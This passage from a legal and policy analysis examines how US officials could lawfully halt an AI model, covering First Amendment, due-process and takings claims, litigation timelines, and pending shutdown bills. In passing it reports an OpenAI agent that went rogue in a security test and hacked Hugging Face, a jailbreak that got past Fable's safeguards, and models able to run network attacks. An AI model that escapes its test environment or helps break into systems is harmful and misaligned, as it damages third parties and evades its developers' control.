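This is a form of intermediate scrutiny, the standard that the TikTok ban survived in *Garland*. Courts have often applied it to software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because Congress was concerned with what the program did.

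### An order against a model that finds flaws

Suppose Commerce halts a model and gives one reason, that it helps people find flaws in software.

The developer would argue that the order restricts speech based on its content and should therefore face strict scrutiny. When a user pastes in code, the model may explain in English that line 40 lets an attacker read other people's passwords. A security researcher could publish the same explanation in a journal, and officials object to it because of what it teaches. The developer would add that the order is far too broad, since it blocks recipes and history essays as well as security advice, and that it leaves other models on sale that find the same flaws. EFF made much of this argument in June 2026, comparing the Fable order with the encryption controls of the 1990s. It also said the order kept the best tools from people trying to fix software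 before attackers exploited it.

Commerce would argue that a halt targets the model's ability to search millions of lines of code, write a working attack and, when connected to the right tools, carry it out. It would compare the halt to the order in *Corley* and treat the lost recipes and essays as incidental. If the model itself breaks into computers, Commerce could also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. Selling books did not protect the owner, because the closure had nothing to do with them.

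Even under strict scrutiny, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this shows that courts will accept a speculative danger as a compelling reason. But the law in *Holder* covered only help given to named groups and left people free to say the same things independently, whereas Commerce would be cutting off everyone.

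The developer has the better argument if the order is based on the model's explanations of flaws. EFF weakens its case by calling the model's abilities hardly new, because the UK's tests had found that Mythos could carry out a long attack on a corporate network. That is much more than explaining a flaw. An order that barred the model from attacking live systems but let it answer questions would probably survive under *O'Brien*. To halt the whole model, the government would need evidence that no filter could separate the two uses. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether a filter could.

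### A hearing before or after

A developer could also claim that a halt denied it due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing, and set out three things for judges to weigh:

1. how important the private interest is
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
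3. what the government's interest is, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Anthropic would do well on the first two. Fable was a major product, and the company's own tests later cast doubt on the report that prompted the order. A company also has to hear the government's reasons before it can correct errors in them, and Just Security pointed out soon after the shutdown that the government had not publicly explained what the threat was or how a developer could remove it.

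Commerce would argue that the halt was too urgent to wait for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let health inspectors condemn rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to an AI halt. The Court upheld inspectors' statutory power to close a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public, but the statute defined that danger and gave mine owners a prompt hearing after the closure. Lutnick's letter neither defined the danger nor provided a prompt hearing, so urgency would have excused it for only a short time.

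National security does not remove the right to a hearing either. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near Navy training airspace. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court ruled that Ralls could still challenge the procedure.

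*Ralls* would therefore help a developer facing an export letter, where Congress has also limited judicial review. Anthropic owns Fable and has contracts to supply it, which look at least as much like property as the wind farms did. The government would cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), which held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is stronger for customers abroad than for those in the United States. Even under *Ralls*, a company is entitled only to a fair procedure. The court did not let Ralls see classified evidence, and it did not cancel the order to sell the wind farms.

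A developer might also object that officials had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court allowed such a claim by a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land to connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. But the government needs only a rational reason for the different treatment. Mark and Scher doubt that an AI developer would win on this claim, and Amazon's warning about Fable would probably be a sufficient reason.

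### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher note that a developer's investment in a model might support such a claim, but a temporary halt would probably not qualify. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, far longer than the 19 days Fable was offline, was not automatically a taking. Judges look instead at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

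Owners of goods usually do worse in takings claims than owners of land. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let the government ban the sale of existing objects made with eagle feathers without paying the dealers, who could still keep the objects or charge people to see them. A developer under a halt keeps its weights and, depending on the order, may still use the model internally. A permanent ban on a model that cost billions of dollars to train would be harder for the government to defend, but it would argue that a company selling a tool with known hacking abilities should have expected regulation.

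The developer would have a much better claim to compensation if officials took over the model than if they ordered it shut down. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to compensate a company after seizing its mine to prevent a wartime strike, but the gold-mine owners in *Central Eureka* got nothing when the government ordered them to close. Courts also treat trade secrets as property, so the government might have to pay if it ordered the developer to hand over Fable's weights, even if it owed nothing for ordering Fable switched off.

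## How fast would a court act, and what could it order?

The government usually owes a company nothing for a temporary halt, so a developer's most valuable remedy is an early court order suspending the halt while the case continues. Anthropic got one against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued. But an appeals court can suspend the judge's order, and officials can often end the case by withdrawing the halt.

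### Who can sue, and where

To have standing under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete and either present or imminent. A developer that has to switch off its product meets this test easily. A cloud company that has to stop serving the model and a customer that loses access probably meet it too. A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone. A state would have to show harm of its own, such as its agencies losing a model they used to check their software.

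Most challenges begin in a federal district court. A company suing a federal department can generally choose among its home district, the district where the events happened, and Washington. In an export-control case, judges in Washington have to follow *Changji Esquel*, which requires a clear and mandatory prohibition, while a judge in San Francisco could read the law differently. But ECRA's exemption from the APA applies in both places.

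Congress has reserved some disputes for particular courts, which is why Anthropic had to bring two cases against the Pentagon. A plaintiff who wins in the wrong court can lose the judgment on appeal. Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys, persuaded a district judge in Washington that the emergency tariffs were unlawful. The Supreme Court agreed but threw out the judgment because the case belonged in the Court of International Trade, according to the Congressional Research Service.

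### The first days

A developer would normally switch the model off before suing, because the government's order binds it until a court intervenes. Its lawyers would file a complaint with sworn statements about the damage and ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that lasts until the judge can hold a proper hearing. If the judge grants one without hearing the government, it expires within 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it only once, for the same length.

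When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within half an hour of his announcement, asking for a restraining order. The judge set a hearing for the next morning, and a second judge denied the request because he thought the government's interests outweighed the companies'. The companies did not get a preliminary injunction until April 30, 22 days after the seizure.

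A preliminary injunction lasts until the judge decides the case, which can take months. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
3. the balance of hardships favours it
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

In the Ninth Circuit, "serious questions" like those the WeChat users raised can satisfy the first factor if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor.

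When the government is the defendant, judges consider the third and fourth factors together, and military needs can outweigh almost any other interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups seeking to protect whales had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar off southern California. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, reasoning that sailors needed realistic training, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. A judge who doubts that an order against a model is lawful might likewise leave it in force if officials credibly predict that hackers would use the model against hospitals.

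The developer's best response would be to ask for narrower relief. A judge could suspend an export letter for users in the United States and leave it in force abroad, or restore hosted access while keeping the controls on weights. Commerce would find it hard to argue that such an arrangement is unworkable, because it let selected institutions use Mythos two weeks after its letter.

At the end of the case, the judge can make an injunction permanent. The test is similar, except that the plaintiff must actually have won. In the Pentagon case, the government told Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction because the company was still speaking freely, its valuation had risen, and agencies had not ended its contracts. Lin answered that her March injunction was the reason. The government also argued that cancelling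 the designation would be enough, but she disagreed because that would not stop agencies from carrying out President Trump's separate directive or retaliating again.

A permanent injunction does not guarantee that the model stays available. Officials could try again with a better record or under a different statute, and no court would force a developer to offer a model it had decided to withdraw.

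### When the government appeals

The government can ask for a stay, which suspends a judge's ruling during an appeal. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the appeals court considers whether the government is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. Appeals courts often pause a ruling for a few days while they read the arguments.

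Both of the best-known Supreme Court defeats for emergency economic powers followed long stays of this kind. An appeals court suspended the steel injunction on the day the judge issued it, and the government kept the mills for another month. In the tariff litigation, the trade court ruled against the president on May 28, 2025, and the Federal Circuit suspended the ruling the next day. Importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case, 268 days after the first ruling. Importers can seek refunds of those duties, but a developer has no one to compensate it for customers who moved to a competitor.

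The government does not always ask for a stay. It appealed Lin's March injunction but never sought an emergency stay. When she issued her final ruling in August, it asked for a stay of only seven days. Lin refused because officials had complied with the earlier injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm from it.

### Whom a ruling protects

A single district judge could once stop the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country, but the Supreme Court restricted that practice in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Three judges had each issued such an injunction against President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court held, six to three, that these "universal" injunctions probably exceed the judges' authority. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion traced that authority to a 1789 statute, which gave federal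 courts the remedies that English courts of equity used at the time. Those courts generally granted relief only to the parties in a case.

Judges can still give a plaintiff complete relief, even if other people benefit incidentally. In Barrett's example, an order protecting a pregnant plaintiff's own child would give her complete relief without covering other families. The states' claim was harder to assess because families move across state lines, and the Court sent that question back to the lower courts.

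Courts still grant universal relief, though less often since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 cases with nationwide injunctions from the first five months of Trump's second term. A year after the decision, 14 of those injunctions were still in effect, and courts had narrowed only two to the named plaintiffs. During that year, judges issued nationwide injunctions in 16 more cases. Sohoni (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, lists several other ways to get the same result, including class actions and suits by associations and states.

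The most important of these routes is the APA. It tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, which many judges take to mean cancelling the action for everyone. Section 705 also lets them postpone an action while the case continues. The Court said in *CASA* that it was not deciding whether the APA lets judges cancel agency actions. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* notes that Justice Gorsuch had earlier thought it odd for Congress to put such a sweeping remedy in the APA. According to Just Security, the government now argues that section 705 protects only the people who sue. Some courts have rejected that view, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026).

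*CASA* makes little difference if a developer challenges an order addressed to it alone, because suspending the order lets the developer serve all its customers again. It matters much more when only a customer sues. Had Legion LegalTech won an injunction in June, the judge might have told Commerce only to let Anthropic serve Legion. Anthropic could probably have restored service to Legion alone, but other customers would have stayed offline unless they sued too or Legion turned its case into a class action. A customer challenging an order under IEEPA could ask the judge to cancel it for everyone under the APA, but Congress has barred such APA claims against export controls.

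### Evidence the developer cannot see

Officials who halt a model for security reasons will probably rely on classified evidence. IEEPA expressly lets the government show such evidence to the judge alone, and courts have accepted the same practice under other laws. This need not cause much delay, because federal judges can read classified documents without a security clearance.

The greater problem is that the judge hears only one side. Suppose a secret report describes how a model broke into a power grid's control software. The developer's engineers might know that an older model sold to the public can do the same thing, but they would never learn that the question had come up.

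In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have tried to reduce this unfairness, such as by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the file. But the court decided the mistake had not affected the outcome, and the charity remained under sanctions. Anthropic would have a better argument than most companies for seeing the evidence, because the Pentagon has already cleared it to support top-secret work. But even someone with a clearance can read a classified document only if the government agrees that they need it.

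The government can sometimes use the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court altogether. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it even from the judge. Using the privilege would be awkward for a department defending a halt, because the government cannot rely on evidence it has removed from the case.

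### If officials withdraw the order

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. When officials withdraw an order and the model becomes available again, a judge usually has nothing left to stop, and the case is moot. Legion dropped its lawsuit at that point, although its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane.

Something similar happened in Washington in August 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi issued an order to put a federal official in charge of the city's police. She rescinded it the day the city sued. The president's temporary power over the police expired on September 10, and the city dropped its suit later that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025).

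A plaintiff that wants to continue can use two exceptions. Under one, a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. Otherwise, defendants could stop whenever they were about to lose and resume later. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took an American off its No Fly List during his lawsuit and declared that it would not put him back based on current information. The Supreme Court unanimously let him continue because new information might lead to the same treatment. Lutnick went further than the officials in *Fikre* by expressly keeping the power to reimpose the controls on Fable. Commerce would answer that it lifted them because Anthropic had fixed the safeguard, not to avoid a ruling.

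The other exception is for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The government's action must end too soon for courts to review it fully, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. The Supreme Court treated a period of less than two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), so an 18-day order would easily meet the first condition. A developer that keeps releasing more capable models has a better argument on the second condition than a customer, who cannot know which model officials will restrict next. A ruling under either exception would come too late to restore access during the halt, but it could govern the next order.

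### How long earlier cases took

The days in this table run from the government's announcement.

| Government action | First ruling against it | Final outcome | In force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | April 30 (22 days) | Supreme Court: unlawful, June 2 (55 days) | Yes; an appeals court suspended the first ruling the same day |
| WeChat order, August 6, 2020 | September 19 (44 days) | No final ruling; revoked June 9, 2021 (307 days) | No; the judge blocked the ban before it began |
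| TikTok order, August 6, 2020 | September 27 (52 days) | No final ruling; revoked June 9, 2021 (307 days) | No; judges blocked each part before it began |
| Emergency tariffs, February 1 and April 2, 2025 | May 28 (116 and 56 days) | Supreme Court: unlawful, February 20, 2026 (384 and 324 days) | Yes; an appeals court suspended the first ruling the next day |
| Measures against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | March 26 (27 days) | District court: unlawful, August 27 (181 days) | Only until the March injunction |
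| Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, March 3, 2026 | None | D.C. Circuit: upheld, September 25 (206 days); rehearing requested | Yes |
| Export letter on Fable and Mythos, June 12, 2026 | None | No ruling; lifted June 30 (18 days) | Yes |

Part of each delay came from the plaintiffs. Anthropic took ten days to sue over the February measures, and Legion took eleven to sue over the export letter. The first ruling came 9 days after the lawsuit for TikTok, 17 for Anthropic, 29 for the WeChat users and 44 for the small businesses that challenged the tariffs. Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued.

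An AI developer should expect a worse outcome than the plaintiffs in the app cases got. Trump's 2020 orders gave 45 days' notice, so judges could act before users lost access. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, so Fable would have been offline for weeks even if a judge had acted as quickly as the judges did in 2020.

A halt of two or three weeks may therefore end before any judge rules on it. If a halt lasts several months and somebody sues, a court will probably issue at least a preliminary ruling, but a final one could take a year. The steel case was much quicker only because the Supreme Court took it without waiting for the appeals court to finish.

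These are rough guides, because the table has only seven government actions, which fall under several different laws and are not a random sample. They are well known partly because the stakes were high and, in most of them, the government persisted long enough for a judge to rule. When a company gives way after a private phone call, there is no court record.

### Why a developer might not sue

HSF Kramer suggested after the June order that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation. Anthropic's experience offers some support. By talking to Commerce, the company restored Mythos to selected customers in 14 days and got the restrictions on both models lifted in 18. If it had sued over the letter and the case had moved at the pace of its Pentagon case, the first injunction would have come on day 27, and Anthropic would have had to win it without relying on the APA.

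A ruling for Commerce would also have given the government a precedent for treating hosted access as an export. A win might have done Anthropic little good if an appeals court had suspended the ruling. During the case, the company would have been arguing in court about a security flaw while its customers watched, against officials whose cooperation it needed for its next release.

Each developer may be right to settle, but as long as they all do, none of them will find out whether Commerce can lawfully restrict a hosted model. A company can also sue and negotiate at the same time, as Anthropic did when it discussed Mythos with the government during the Pentagon lawsuits.

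## Do improvised emergency powers suit the risks of AI?

Congress had other purposes in mind when it wrote the laws that officials might use to halt a model. These laws may still be better than nothing in an emergency, but each depends on a particular fact, such as an export, a foreign interest or a shortage, that may have little to do with what makes a model dangerous.

### What these powers do well

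Officials already have these powers, whereas a new regulator would need staff and rules before it could do much. Two bills now before the House would give agencies 90 or 180 days just to write their first rules.

Export letters are also fast. Users lost Fable less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. He did not have to seek public comment, and officials can base such a letter on intelligence they could not publish without revealing its source. They can lift the controls just as easily. Lutnick loosened them in stages and ended them after 18 days.

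Another advantage of a letter is that it needs no technical definition of a dangerous model. Many AI bills cover only models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, the threshold used in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Newer models also improve when given more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold does not measure.

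Commerce officials can argue that the June controls worked. Kessler told Congress that the controls were based on an evaluation of the risks, and Anthropic brought Fable back with a new filter against the reported technique. A slower process might have left the flaw unfixed for weeks.

### A hosted model used for hacking

In a case somewhat worse than Fable's, criminals might get around a hosted model's safeguards and use it to hack into hospitals. Commerce could send another export letter, which would apply to foreign users. The June letter stopped Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

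Anthropic may be able to sort its users by nationality next time, since it now allows itself to collect that data. The more precisely it then followed the order, the less the order would do about domestic criminals. For example, an American extortionist in Ohio would keep the model while a German hospital's security team lost it.

An order under IEEPA would have the same gap. The FTC could ask a judge to cut off all users, but it would have to show that the model's dangers outweighed its benefits to harmless users. Asking the company by phone to halt the deployment might work faster than either, if it agreed.

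None of these measures would cover other developers' models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable, but a letter to Anthropic would not restrict Kimi. The measures are also blunt. An engineer would probably start by suspending the attackers' accounts and blocking their technique. Commerce could try to achieve the same by attaching conditions to a licence, but Lutnick's first letter simply restricted both models.

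### Why nationality is a poor test

R Street, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people open an account with an email address rather than a passport, and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. The June order also did not stop an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

Export controls can work without physical chokepoints, contrary to R Street's argument. Export law has covered software and technical drawings for decades, and employers routinely check the immigration status of engineers who work on controlled designs. Anthropic could do the same for the employees who handle its weights. But checking every customer would be much harder, and officials would learn little about what each customer intended to do.

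Where users are and whom they work for can be reasons to treat them differently. American police can arrest a hacker in Ohio but usually not one in Russia, and a foreign army might copy a model's abilities. But citizenship is a poor guide to a person's location or employer. Lutnick's letter covered a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not an American in Ohio secretly working for a foreign intelligence service.

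Commerce seems to have seen the problem. When it let some customers use Mythos again on June 26, it approved named institutions and their foreign employees. Officials were now deciding which organisations to trust, and that approach makes more sense for a tool that can both repair software and attack it.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

Officials can do very little if a developer publishes a model's weights and the model later proves dangerous. Commerce could try to make an American developer take the weights down, but export rules largely exempt published software, and IEEPA's exemption for information may cover them. If the model is Chinese, Commerce might be able to forbid American companies to host it or build products on it, under the supply-chain rules it used against Kaspersky.

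Such a ban would affect cloud companies and law-abiding businesses. It would miss copies on private computers and almost everyone abroad, including many of the people most likely to misuse the model.

A purpose-built law would not solve this either. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, along with modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, so it would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy.

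Congress faced a similar problem with medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to recall a dangerous device from distributors and, in most cases, hospitals, but not from individual patients, who get a warning instead. The warning works fairly well because patients don't want a faulty device, but a criminal who has downloaded a model for hacking will ignore it.

After publication, officials would do better to warn software makers and help them repair the flaws the model can find. To stop the model, officials would have to act before publication, when the free-speech objection to doing so is strongest.

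### A model still inside the company

*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent went rogue during a security test in July 2026 and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test prompted models to attempt advanced hacking and used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

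Existing powers are weakest against internal tests, because most of them regulate a company's dealings with others and an internal test involves no customer or sale. An export letter could bar OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the weights, possibly including someone who knew how to stop the agent, but their American colleagues could keep running it.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad. A supply-chain designation affects only what the government and its contractors buy. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could demand reports from the company, but they could reserve its computers only if the country needed them for defence. The president might contain an agent by using his power to close wire facilities to disconnect its data centre, but he would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one.

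Prosecutors could investigate, though computer-crime laws usually require intent. A victim could ask a judge for an injunction. In practice, officials would probably phone the company. If the company said it had halted the deployment, they would have no easy way to check.

### Objections and replies

Critics object most often that Lutnick applied no standard. Rozenshtein called his order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". R Street complained that Commerce had published no criteria, and that the order amounted to the mandatory preclearance the White House had disclaimed ten days earlier. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security the day after the shutdown, Hendrix (2026) saw further evidence that AI needs a regulatory system with "a more stable equilibrium".

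The government could fairly defend broad wording on the grounds that nobody can write a precise standard for abilities that no model has shown before. But that doesn't explain why Lutnick's letter restricted the models simply "until further notice". An official who can't define every danger in advance can still say what worries him about a particular model and what would satisfy him.

The lack of a published technical finding is harder to excuse. Kessler referred members of Congress to the government's testing centre, but Commerce never released an analysis showing that the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials might reasonably withhold instructions for an attack, but they could still have published a summary or shown the details to Anthropic, which already had clearance for top-secret work.

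Critics also suspected favouritism. R Street objected that the government had restricted a disfavoured company while leaving GPT-5.5 alone, although the same technique worked on it. Defense Secretary Hegseth weakened the government's case when he wrote after the export order, in a statement Rozenshtein quotes, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government's best answer is that Amazon's warning was about Fable, and that officials can act on a known problem without first testing every competitor's model. That would justify a few days' difference in treatment, but after that officials should have tested the other models too or explained why they saw no need.

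A new statute alone would not end favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, the political appointee who signed the June letter. He would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official.

The June order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, and Anthropic lost two products for more than two weeks. A developer that fears the same might test less, or ask its partners to keep quiet. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened, and developers have their own reasons to find flaws before criminals do. But aviation regulators addressed this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA. The House bills would instead make reporting compulsory, within 72 hours or 15 days, but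 only for serious incidents.

Finally, R Street warned that foreign governments would see American models as unreliable and build or buy alternatives. Allies would also suffer if hackers misused a model, and they accept American conditions on other sensitive technology, such as fighter aircraft. But they know those conditions when they sign the contract, whereas Fable's foreign customers had no warning and didn't know how long the restriction would last. A law with published conditions could still cut customers off, but they could plan for it.

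### Anthropic's case for a blocking power

Anthropic does not oppose every power to stop a model. In an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks". Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

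Anthropic would benefit from such a law. It already tests its models extensively, so it could meet a testing requirement more cheaply than a small competitor, and a law that bound every developer would stop rivals from selling what Anthropic held back. Outside assessment would also have helped it in June, when its account of the jailbreak was much milder than the government's. These benefits don't make the proposal wrong. Amodei was asking for a power that officials could use against his own products, and R Street and Rozenshtein, who don't sell models, also want clearer rules.

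### How other regulators stop dangerous products

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order at once if its administrator believes that an air-safety emergency requires it, but it must then begin a proceeding immediately. On March 13, 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft, citing new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking data. The grounding lasted 20 months.

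Although the FAA had the power to ground the plane, it did so only after many other countries had. But its procedure has a useful safeguard. When the FAA revokes an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days.

The FDA persuades companies to recall most products voluntarily. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a medical device will cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the device. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, and the FDA can order a recall only after offering that hearing.

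The European Union has the nearest existing equivalent for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's power covers only the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it might not cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

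American officials could copy these procedures more easily than they could acquire the knowledge behind them. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX and had detailed standards for safe flight. For AI, by contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the dangerous properties of models as still murky and contested, and think regulation should mainly gather evidence for now. They would regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of a particular model. This would let a regulator see internal work, but an emergency order would still have to specify what the company must stop doing.

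### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to the danger, from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and warn users, and the department would check that the company had complied. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

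The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. He could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and a final order would need written reasons. Every order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. Fines could reach $10 million a day.

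| Power | Trigger | Evidence | Time limit | Hearing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, June 2026 | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology | None published | None | None offered | No APA review |
| FAA emergency order | An air-safety emergency that needs immediate action | Substantial evidence, if a court reviews it | None fixed | Proceeding begins at once; five-day outside review for certificates | Federal appeals court |
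| FDA device order | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA finding | None fixed | Within 10 days | Federal court |
| EU AI Act | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission can evaluate the model | None fixed | Usually at least 10 working days to respond first, except in urgent cases | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control or at least 10 deaths | Department's determination | None | Petition within 48 hours; answer within 5 days | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
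| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding; technical assessment where published methods exist | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Decision within 30 days of a request; Commerce must justify the order | District court in Washington, after a final order |
| California proposal | An emergency | For a future bill to settle | For a future bill to settle | For a future bill to settle | For a future bill to settle |

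The deadlines in Lieu's bill match the FAA's 48 hours and five days, but the company would petition the department that issued the order, not an independent board. If the department did not answer, the petition would fail.

Lieu's bill would also have been an uncertain basis for restricting Fable. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and no one had reported any damage. Homeland Security might argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which the bill counts as a loss of control. But the bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and Fable was three days old. The company's older models might count towards that total, and the department could change the definition by rule.

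The bill also fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The department could answer that the testing exclusion does not apply, because an agent loose on another company's network has left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. That answer would not address the second limit, because OpenAI had not offered the model to anyone.

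The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, so it would fill the largest gap in existing law if officials could show a risk of catastrophe. It might also have allowed an order against Fable. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily find from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so Anthropic's discovery that rival models could write the same exploit would not have qualified. Anthropic could still have argued that help available from several public models is not the rare assistance the bill is meant to stop.

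The bill would eventually give developers more protection than they have under export law. But no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, so a model could be offline for 45 days without a judge assessing the evidence. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but as worded, that might not help a developer that accused officials of retaliating against its speech.

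The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent them from using an export letter to avoid the hearing. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could claim that this was a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

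Neither bill had left committee by late November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23. Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19 but had not published its text. Lieu's bill was with the Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act were only weeks old.

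### California's proposal

On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

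Congress might override parts of such a law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. That ban would probably cover California's testing requirement but might not cover the state's shutdown power, because emergency orders are not on the list and the bill's rule about exclusive procedures applies only to federal officials. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

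A state power could be especially useful against a model that has not left the company, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco. California officials could inspect an office there and order its managers to stop a system without having to show that anyone had exported or sold it. They would have less control over a data centre in Texas, and a developer that disliked the law could move some of its work there.
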